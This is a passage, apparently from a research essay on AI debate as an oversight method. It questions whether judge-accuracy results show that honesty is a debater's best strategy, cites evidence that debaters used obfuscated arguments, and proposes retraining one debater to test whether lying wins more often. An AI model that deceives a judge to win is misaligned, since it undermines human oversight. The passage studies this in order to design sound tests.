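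These results measure the judge's accuracy with particular debaters, but they don't test whether honesty is a debater's best reply, which is what the equilibrium arguments are about. A judge can be right 85% of the time simply because the debaters have not yet learned to lie well. The evidence on obfuscated arguments is more informative about debaters' strategy, and it is less encouraging. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may start using them in some settings.

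To test for equilibrium play, an experimenter could train both debaters, then freeze Bob and keep training Ann with rewards only for winning. Suppose Ann won 80% of debates against this Bob when she was honest, and after retraining she wins 90% by giving false answers. Then honesty was not her best reply, however accurate the judge had been before. The experimenter would then need to retrain Bob and see whether he can beat the new lies without losing to the old ones. If he can't, he may be able to beat each lie separately but have no single strategy that beats them all.
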